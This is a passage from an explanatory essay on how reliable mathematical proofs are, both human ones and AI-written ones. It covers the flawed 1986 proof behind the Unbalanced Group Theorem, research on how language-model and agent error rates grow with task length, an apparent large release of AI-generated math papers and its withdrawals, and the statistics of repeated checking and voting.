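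The most serious problem concerned the theorem named in the title of Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). Cook defines "unbalanced" in terms of O(G), the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is one that can be factored out of the group. An involution is an element t that has no effect when applied twice, and its centralizer C(t) is the set of elements that commute with t. The group G is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

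One example is the group G of all rearrangements of seven cards that amount to an even number of swaps. Let t be the rearrangement that swaps cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4. Cycling cards 5, 6 and 7 commutes with t, and the three ways of cycling them, including the one that moves nothing, form a normal subgroup of C(t). G is simple, so it has no such normal subgroup, and O(G) contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing. G is therefore unbalanced.

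The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies unbalanced groups, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups uses it. Mathematicians worked on the theorem in parts. *Finite groups with small unbalancing 2-components* reduces the question to the smallest possible exceptions and lists the results then known about them. In 2026 Axiom Math found that a 1986 proof of the theorem relied on an assertion that has counterexamples.

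The classification itself is unaffected. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* notes that other proofs of the Unbalanced Group Theorem remain valid. The team also wrote a new proof, drawing on Ronald Solomon's 1976 work, and used it in the Lean version. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel has checked every logical step of the classification's proof.

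If the formalisation covered all 15,000 pages, 34 noteworthy problems is about one for every 440 pages. All 34 proved repairable, so someone who assumed that any such problem is fatal would have wrongly rejected the classification. If one in ten problems of this kind were beyond repair, and they were independent, the chance of all 34 being repairable would be less than 3%.

This is good evidence for Mumford's principle in a theory that experts had used and corrected for decades, but much weaker evidence for it in an ordinary paper with a handful of readers. Even in this theory, the 1986 proof went uncorrected for 40 years, until people who were rewriting every line fixed it.

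### What an incorrect proof is worth

Some philosophers think this concern with correctness misses much of the point of proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and epistemically valuable if it does the jobs mathematicians want proofs to do, above all helping them understand the structures they study.

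Weatherall and Wolfson argue against what philosophers call the Standard View, on which an ordinary proof justifies its theorem only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. They accept that good proofs can generally be formalized but deny that this is what makes them good. They think the formal version gets its authority from the informal one, because logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted.

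The argument that correctness is not enough is fairly easy to accept, since a flawless proof can establish something nobody cares about or be impossible for anyone to understand. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that an AI system does not contribute to mathematics merely by generating correct proofs. They allow that knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others, even if its proof gives nobody any insight. Someone who only wants to use the theorem may need to know only that it is true.

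They argue that correctness is not necessary, partly because some flawed proofs have been useful. A flawed proof can contain a sound strategy badly carried out, introduce a technique that works elsewhere, or expose an interesting gap. In one example from Brent's history, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the error, and the first correct proof, in 1976, used some of his ideas. In another, Poincaré discovered the phenomenon of chaos while correcting his prize paper.

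One could object that an argument with a serious error only looks like a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson anticipate this objection and accept calling such arguments valuable attempts instead, so the disagreement is partly about the word "proof". They also say that justification is not their main subject, so their view is compatible with requiring that a theorem be true before anyone relies on it. Whatever other cryptographers learned from OCB2's proof did not help the people whose data OCB2 was protecting.

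Kempe's ideas were useful whether or not anyone had spotted his mistake, but Poincaré found chaos because he had accepted that his result was wrong. Until somebody finds the error, a proof that gives others ideas to build on can spread a false belief more effectively than one that doesn't, as happened when other people built on Baker's argument.

Weatherall and Wolfson hold that confidence in a proof should come from the activity of creating, refining and checking it, and that the marks on the page mean nothing without that activity. Deligne's note-taking supports this view, since it was such an activity and it worked. But seminars had also studied Voevodsky's paper since 1993, and they missed that one of its lemmas could not be repaired. Someone who relies on a theorem therefore has to find out which steps its readers actually checked.

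## How model errors grow with the number of steps

Researchers can directly measure how an AI model's error rate changes with the length of a task by giving it the same kind of task at several lengths and checking every step. The surveys of published proofs don't show how the error rate changes with a proof's length.

### From step accuracy to achievable length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the product rule. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

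H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps correctly, and one with 99.9% has the same chance of completing 693. On a test made of single steps, this gain in accuracy looks negligible. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

To test whether real models follow the formula, the researchers designed a long task that needs no ingenuity. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The first models they tested were versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

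All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right through 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn. The error rate must have risen, and Sinha and colleagues did find that accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

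Answering without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even seven numbers in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning version, could add over 100. The table gives the longest sums that four leading models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time. The last column applies the product rule to those lengths.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
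| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A long sum is an imperfect substitute for a derivation because one can add the numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again substantially increased the length of chain the models could handle.

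### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

The error rate in the running-total task could have risen because the conversation got longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

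Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect under the same conditions, but even they did worse the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It is much like the drift that Razied described in the debate over LeCun's argument.

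Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded success at the task rather than plausible continuation. Another is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. If the second reason is correct, the result is less reassuring for long derivations. The context contained wrong answers from earlier turns but not wrong reasoning, so the experiment did not test how a mistake 5,000 tokens back affects a trace the model is still writing.

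Deleting most of the history also helped the models without reasoning, because the latest total contains everything needed for the next turn. In Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), however, a shorter history made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. That study tested nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Deleting text presumably helps only if the remaining text includes everything later steps depend on, which in a proof means every definition and lemma still in use.

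Mittal's results also show why a good exponential fit is weak evidence for a constant error rate. An exponential described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. A constant error rate would have given 76% with 16 links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

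### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models solve puzzles up to a certain size and fail almost completely on larger ones. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers took this failure as a sign that the models' reasoning was much more limited than it appeared.

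Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write the answer. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the 15-disk solution would take over 300,000 tokens. A grader who looks only at the final answer can't distinguish a model that ran out of space from one that made a wrong move.

Sinha and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the models seem to have had the right method but slipped while carrying it out. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. The product rule shows how rare slips can look like a collapse. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it will solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks 2% of the time. The success rate falls this quickly, at the same error rate per move, because each additional disk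 roughly doubles the number of moves.

Newer results suggest that both limited space and faulty execution cause failures. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used chains of statements about who is in front of or behind whom, each in two logically equivalent wordings. In a condition with a limit of 24,000 tokens, 87% of the prompts in the original wording got a right answer, and the rest got only unfinished answers. But on chains of length 2,048, GPT-5.4 finished every answer and got only 94% right in one wording and 65% in the other.

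*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) supports the view that errors often come from execution. On tasks such as tracking permutations, arithmetic and circuits, models scored between 17% and 45% when they wrote out every step themselves, and between 77% and 95% when they could delegate the work to a tool. A mathematician with a long routine calculation should therefore probably ask the model to write and run a program.

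### How far current models get

The length at which models start to fail depends heavily on the task. On the front-and-behind chains, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect up to length 1,024 at medium and high reasoning effort. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), which tests logical deduction with two possible answers, the newer GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate only to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 to depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to chance by 22. Most of the other models declined steeply after depth 10. One level of depth in that test probably takes much more work than one link in a chain.

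*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) shows similar differences within a single model. In one domain, a Claude model got 98% of five-step problems and 55% of 50-step problems right. The benchmark's fitted accuracy of 98.7% per step predicts 52% at 50 steps, so a constant error rate fits that domain well. In another domain, the same model got 35% of five-step problems right and almost none of the longer ones.

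The cause of these errors is still uncertain. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a single formula to describe how three models' accuracy varies with length when they reverse lists or work through chains of simple arithmetic. The formula fits well overall, though it overestimates one model's accuracy on short lists. The paper suggests that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines how much each piece of earlier text influences the next token. If so, the errors come from accumulated noise rather than an inability to combine steps.

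### The same steps in a longer task

All these curves compare short tasks with long ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested something more specific, which is whether a given step becomes more error-prone when the task around it is longer. The model starts with a number and repeatedly computes

next value = a × current value + b,

taking a new a and b from two lists at each step. Zhao wrote 100 of these chains in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) of the long one.

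Two more sets of chains gave similar results for Qwen3-8B. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Some of those runs gave no readable answer, but if every such run had been right on the first 48 steps, the gap would still have been at least 22.8 points.

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists seem to have been the main cause, since most of the loss remained when Zhao supplied the 48-step lists but asked for only 24 values. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half of the loss. Wan and colleagues found a similar effect when they lengthened the documents without adding lookups, but they added far more text.

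The second half of the long version was also much less reliable than the first. If both halves had been equally reliable, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, the error rate fell to about that of a short task. Splitting a long calculation can therefore help a great deal if somebody has checked the value passed from one part to the next.

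Both models are small, and the experiment used only one kind of arithmetic. In this case, though, multiplying error rates from short derivations would clearly greatly overestimate the accuracy of a long one.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Most real work has no agreed number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It tests agents, models that can take actions such as running code. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

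Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent that has succeeded so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of human work. This chance is the hazard, written here as h. If we divide a task of length t into n equal stretches, the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ht) as the stretches get shorter. The 50% and 80% horizons, T₅₀ and T₈₀, then satisfy

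e^(−hT₅₀) = 0.5 and e^(−hT₈₀) = 0.8.

Taking logarithms and dividing gives

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.322.

Whatever the hazard, the 80% horizon is thus about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a 70th. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

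METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the 0.322 that a constant hazard predicts, given the noise in the data. An exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, and has one adjustable number instead of two. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would therefore imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks that long.

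On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had since reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year. If the hazard were constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours, and at the reported growth rate the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours about six months later.

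These horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which analysed an earlier set of tasks, estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

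### Whether the hazard is constant

Hamilton (2026) doubted the constant hazard because a two-day task probably differs in kind from a two-hour one. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has the form

chance of success = e^(−(t/c)ᵏ),

where c sets the time scale and k the shape. When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. The fitted values were below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and withdrew the original hypothesis. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

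The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table gives values from both curves for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Chance of success at 54 hours | 25% | 35% |
| Chance of success at 108 hours | 6% | 20% |

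METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are even further from a constant hazard. The 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 12-hour 50% horizon. But METR warns that its curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about 0.3 times its 50% horizon, close to what a constant hazard predicts.

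The hazard within each task could be constant even if the curve for a whole set of tasks isn't exponential. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the harder half have a half-life of one hour. The combined curve has a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours and an 80% horizon of about 38 minutes, a quarter as long. The hazard seems to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the successes at longer lengths come mainly from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

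METR's tasks differ in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that if a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also produce it.

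How often repeated runs of the same task agree depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of some length. Two runs of one task would both succeed 25% of the time if every task were equally hard, but 50% of the time if the agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the others. Zhao used the agreement between runs in METR's data to estimate how the hazard changes within a task.

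Zhao's estimate clearly indicated a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models in METR's newer dataset, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was false in the arithmetic experiment. A constant hazard therefore no longer looks like the best description of METR's overall curve, but nobody can yet tell from these data whether agents become more or less error-prone during a particular task.

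To settle this, Zhao suggests that benchmarks use tasks with the same opening steps and record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Mathematics suits this design because a grader can check each lemma of a long proof separately.

### Required length and written length

These experiments and METR's measurements concern how much work a task requires, not how long the model's reasoning trace is. A model may write more when the work goes badly, so long traces can be associated with wrong answers without causing them.

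Suppose a model attempts the same question 100 times. In 70 attempts it finds a good approach at once, writes 2,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. In the other 30 it starts badly, notices the problem, writes 10,000 tokens and is right 50% of the time. The long attempts are much less accurate, but stopping them earlier could have lowered overall accuracy. If stopping at 2,000 tokens would have left those 30 attempts with a 10% chance of being right, the extra writing raised overall accuracy from about 70% to 82%.

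Researchers have to vary the reasoning budget on the same questions to measure the effect of writing more. *Competence-Based Evaluation* did this with GPT-5.4 and found that allowing a low level of reasoning instead of none raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points on the original wording. Higher levels kept the model nearly perfect on longer chains. But more writing doesn't always help. When Sinha and colleagues told Gemma3 models to recheck the whole running total at every turn, accuracy improved at first, but the models then filled their context windows and failed sooner.

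Sometimes the two effects are hard to separate. In Zhao's experiment, with the longer lists, Qwen3-8B wrote 1.42 times as many tokens for the same 24 values and made more mistakes. The extra text might have introduced errors, or the model might have written more because it had trouble finding the right entries. Zhao's classification of the errors could not distinguish these explanations.

Trace length is also an unreliable sign of difficulty. GPT-5.4 got one wording wrong more often on the longest chains, and it wrote longer traces for that wording at high effort but shorter ones at low and medium effort. An unusually long trace may be a reason to check the answer more carefully, but it isn't evidence that a shorter trace would have led to the right answer.

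## Errors in research proofs written by AI

A program can count every mistake a model makes on sums and puzzles because their answers are known, but an error in the proof of a new theorem stays hidden until a person or a proof assistant finds it. OpenAI gave mathematicians a lot to check on October 6, 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts on open problems, all produced by an internal model.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. It also reports that only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs because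 a reader can test the object directly. An average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Leech and colleagues also report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. If that means 42% of the 372 problems, about 156 had one and 216 did not. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

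The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI corrects errors when it can and withdraws a paper when it can't, and said this process is iterative, as with any research manuscript.

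### How one sign invalidated three papers

One of the withdrawn papers was about abelian eightfolds, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the surface of a doughnut. It concerned whether certain features of these shapes, called Weil classes, come from pieces cut out by polynomial equations. This question is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in geometry.

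The argument with the wrong sign needed a certain count to be exactly zero, because its next step used a theorem that applies only in that case. The count has positive and negative terms, and they cancelled only because one sign was wrong. With the correct sign the count isn't zero, so the theorem doesn't apply and the proof fails at that step.

Combing the hair on a ball can fail in the same way. If the hair is combed from the north pole to the south pole, it points away from the north pole on all sides and towards the south pole on all sides, so it has no direction in which to lie flat at either pole. Mathematicians give each of these two bad points a value of +1. By a theorem, if the values on a closed surface add up to zero, the surface can be combed with no bad points.

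For the ball the total is 1 + 1 = 2, so the hair cannot be combed flat everywhere. Someone who gives the south pole a value of −1 will get zero and, by applying a true theorem with valid logic, falsely conclude that it can. This mistake is easy to make because in three dimensions a point with everything flowing into it does count as −1.

A proof that relies on a result from another paper fails if that paper's proof is flawed, even if every step it adds is valid. OpenAI withdrew the other two manuscripts for this reason, so the three withdrawals that Retraction Watch reported should count as one mistake. The withdrawals don't show whether the three papers' theorems are false, because OpenAI withdrew the proofs without refuting the claims.

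### Why three in 722 is not an error rate

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this figure is more like a count of published corrections, which misses most errors. It isn't comparable to the one third of papers in which George Bergman found errors, because he read each paper closely.

The three withdrawals only set a minimum on the number of fatally flawed papers, because nobody has measured recall, the share of fatal errors that readers found in the first day. If readers found all of them, three papers were fatally flawed. If they found 20%, there were about 15, and if they found 5%, there were about 60, or 8% of the release. The low values of recall seem more realistic, because a day is very little time to read 722 research papers.

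The size of the original problem set is another reason for caution. Suppose that whenever the model fails to solve a problem, there is a 1% chance that it produces a wrong proof convincing enough for OpenAI to release. About 37 of the 372 results from 4,000 problems would then be wrong, or 10%. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. At that rate, the same 1% chance would make only about 1% of the results wrong. A model that attempts harder problems can therefore produce a less reliable set of papers even if this chance stays the same, because more of its attempts fail and could be mistaken for successes.

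Measuring an error rate properly requires a fixed set of problems, an attempt at every one, and graders who can recognise a correct solution. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, met these conditions better than the October release. Its ten research-level problems were written by leading experts who had solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten and publishing its attempts, and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

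The main weakness of First Proof as a baseline is that it has only ten problems. If a model got five of them right, its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The October release has plenty of results but no set of graders who had already solved the problems.

A specialist who took a week to check each manuscript would need almost 14 years to check all 722. At three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, producing them took the equivalent of about 47 days, not counting time spent on the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. An independent association of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for this work and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a show of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. 金融界 reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, reposted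 the statement.

On October 24, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite the papers, because they can be hard to understand and may lack citations. Both defects make errors harder to find. A reader who struggles to follow an argument is more likely to accept a step without checking it. If a manuscript uses a known theorem without citing it, the reader may not be able to find the theorem's conditions, which is where the sign error caused a problem.

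### What the Lean proofs change

Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The manuscripts with Lean proofs should therefore contain far fewer fatal errors than the others, and a single rate for the whole release would describe neither group well. If the 42% figure also holds for manuscripts, about 419 had no Lean proof. If the three withdrawn papers were all among them, the minimum rate of fatal errors for that group would be 0.7% instead of 0.4%. That difference matters much less than the unknown recall.

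When a result has a Lean proof, the remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement is wrong. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements are much easier to check than others. The release includes a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function, so a specialist can check it in minutes. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November also implies this result.

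A Lean proof also doesn't correct errors in the manuscript that comes with it. In an earlier project, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used a model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each one. A note from August 2026 describes a reversed condition in one of the lemmas. An error of this kind might be writing "if n is less than k" where the argument needs "if n is greater than k". The Lean version can have the condition right while the manuscript has it backwards, and anyone who takes the lemma from the manuscript will then rely on a false claim. Kevin Buzzard has also reported a false claim in an AI-written exposition. People read expositions to learn what a proof does, and no proof assistant checks them.

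### Results that rely on other new results

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no method can decide this for every equation. The same question about solutions in fractions remained open. The equation above also has solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, but finding one solution is much easier than finding a method that works for all equations.

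A natural approach was to find a formula of a suitable kind that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, because the answer for whole numbers would then carry over to fractions. Nobody found such a formula, and OpenAI's model did not use one in its 62-page proof that no method exists for fractions either. But Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and as of October 10 nobody had confirmed either.

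If each of the three papers has a 10% chance of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are sound is 0.9³, or 73%. If a referee checked every line of the 62 pages and found no errors, that chance would rise only to 81%, because the other two papers would still be unchecked.

The errors may well not be independent, since one model wrote all three papers and could have made the same mistake in each. Without independence, the chance that all three are sound could be anywhere from 70%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 90%, if they always do. A shared mistake would concentrate the errors in fewer cases, so this chain would be more likely to be sound than the product rule implies, but agreement between the papers would be less reassuring. These figures are for the proof, and the theorem is more likely to be true than the proof is to be sound.

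The release's work on the Unique Games Conjecture has a safer structure. The conjecture is, roughly, that for a certain kind of puzzle it is very hard to tell cases where nearly all the constraints can be satisfied from cases where almost none can. Computer scientists already knew that it would imply limits on many other problems. One is to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of a network of corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. If the conjecture is true, and the hardest problems of this general type have no efficient solution, then no efficient method can guarantee to do substantially better.

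The model proved the conjecture, with a Lean proof. It also proved the limit for guards and several other limits directly. *OpenAI Math Collection* explains that the direct proofs rely on older, established results. The limit for guards would therefore still be proved if one of the two arguments contained an error.

This suggests starting with the papers in the release that others rely on, and checking results derived in only one way before those derived in two. The paper on the zeta function was a good early choice for formalisation because four others in the release cite it.

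### Whether an AI-written proof can justify a theorem

One philosophical claim from 2025 is that proofs written by AI cannot give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become.

The difference between a proof and a track record lends this some support. Suppose a model has been right about 999 of its last 1,000 theorems and produces another one. Its record is strong evidence for the new theorem, but it is the same kind of evidence people have for trusting a good weather forecast. Someone who believes the theorem only because of the record cannot explain why it is true, and can only repeat the record to a colleague who doubts it. A proof is supposed to give reasons that anyone with the right training can examine.

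The reply is that a proof's standing depends on how people have checked it, not on where it came from. If a model suggests a solution to an equation, anyone can check it by substitution, regardless of who suggested it. Similarly, someone who works through all 62 pages on Hilbert's problem and the two papers they rely on, and finds every step valid, has the same grounds for accepting the theorem as if a colleague had written the proof.

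The reply seems right to that extent, and if the original claim is right, much of human mathematics is also in doubt. Very few of the people who use the classification of finite simple groups have read its 15,000 pages. If relying on someone else's reliability cannot justify a theorem, these people were not justified in using the classification before the Lean proof, and perhaps still are not.

Human authors understand their proofs, can answer questions about them and risk their reputations if they are wrong. These are good reasons to trust a human author more, because they suggest that errors will be fewer or come to light sooner. But they don't support the claim, which was supposed to hold however reliable the models become. Weatherall and Wolfson's view that confidence comes from creating, refining and checking a proof is more demanding, since a machine-written proof starts without that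 human history. But people can still refine and check it afterwards, as Nellore and colleagues are trying to do.

Where a proof came from still matters when the checking is weak. Suppose 30% of one author's proofs and 5% of another's are flawed, and a quick review passes every sound proof but also half of the flawed ones. Of the proofs that pass, 18% of the first author's and 2.6% of the second's are flawed. If a stricter check passes every sound proof but only one flawed proof in a hundred, those figures fall to 0.4% and 0.05%, and which author wrote the proof makes little practical difference.

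## What repeated checking and voting can remove

A check that finds nothing should raise confidence in a derivation, and how much depends on the checker's miss rate. Take 100 derivations, each with a 70% chance of being sound, and a checker that finds an existing error 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The 70 sound derivations all pass. Of the 30 flawed ones, 12 also pass. A derivation that passes is therefore sound with probability 70/82, or 85%. In general, if s is the chance of soundness before the check and m is the miss rate,

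P(sound after a clean check) = s / (s + (1 − s) × m).

If a second checker has the same miss rate and its misses are independent of the first's, about five of the 12 flawed derivations pass it too, and a derivation that passes both checks has a 94% chance of being sound. If the second checker misses exactly the errors that the first missed, all 12 pass and the chance stays at 85%.

Many real checkers are somewhere in between. For example, a checker might always miss a fifth of all errors, perhaps because it misreads the same definition as the author, but catch each of the others 75% of the time. It would find 60% of all errors in a single pass, so only repeated passes could distinguish it from a checker that has no blind spot and catches each error 60% of the time.

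| Clean passes | Independent misses | A fifth of errors invisible | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 92% | 85% |

False alarms matter much less after a clean pass than after an alarm. If the checker also flagged 10% of sound derivations, one clean pass would still raise the chance that a derivation is sound to 84%. But a flagged derivation would have a 28% chance of being sound, so someone would need to examine the alleged error before rejecting the derivation.

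### Years of use as a check

The same formula applies to a theorem that people have used for years without complaint. The proof again starts with a 70% chance of being sound, and each of 100 users has an independent 2% chance of noticing an error if there is one. All 100 would miss an error 13% of the time, so if none of them reports one, the chance that the proof is sound rises to 95%. If only five of them read the proof and the rest took it on trust, the chance rises only to 72%, even though the theorem has just as many citations.

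A lack of reported errors is also weaker evidence that a proof is correct when some people who find errors don't publish them. If all 100 users read the proof but only half of those who noticed an error would report it, the figure falls from 95% to 86%.

Long use of a theorem should also raise confidence in the theorem more than in its proof, because applying a true theorem never gives an absurd result, even if the proof is flawed. But long use supports the theorem only in the kinds of cases where people have used it, and Roos's false theorem was true in the most familiar cases.

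### Voting on whole answers

A model can easily produce many derivations of the same result, which can then be checked against one another. In whole-answer voting, usually called self-consistency by researchers, the model answers the same question many times and the most common final answer is chosen. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30 attempts out of 100 reach the right answer and the other 70 are spread evenly over 20 wrong ones, the right answer wins easily. But if 40 of those 70 reach the same wrong answer, that answer wins by 40 to 30.

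In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on 70% of questions. A hundred matching answers then have the same 70% chance of being right as a single answer.

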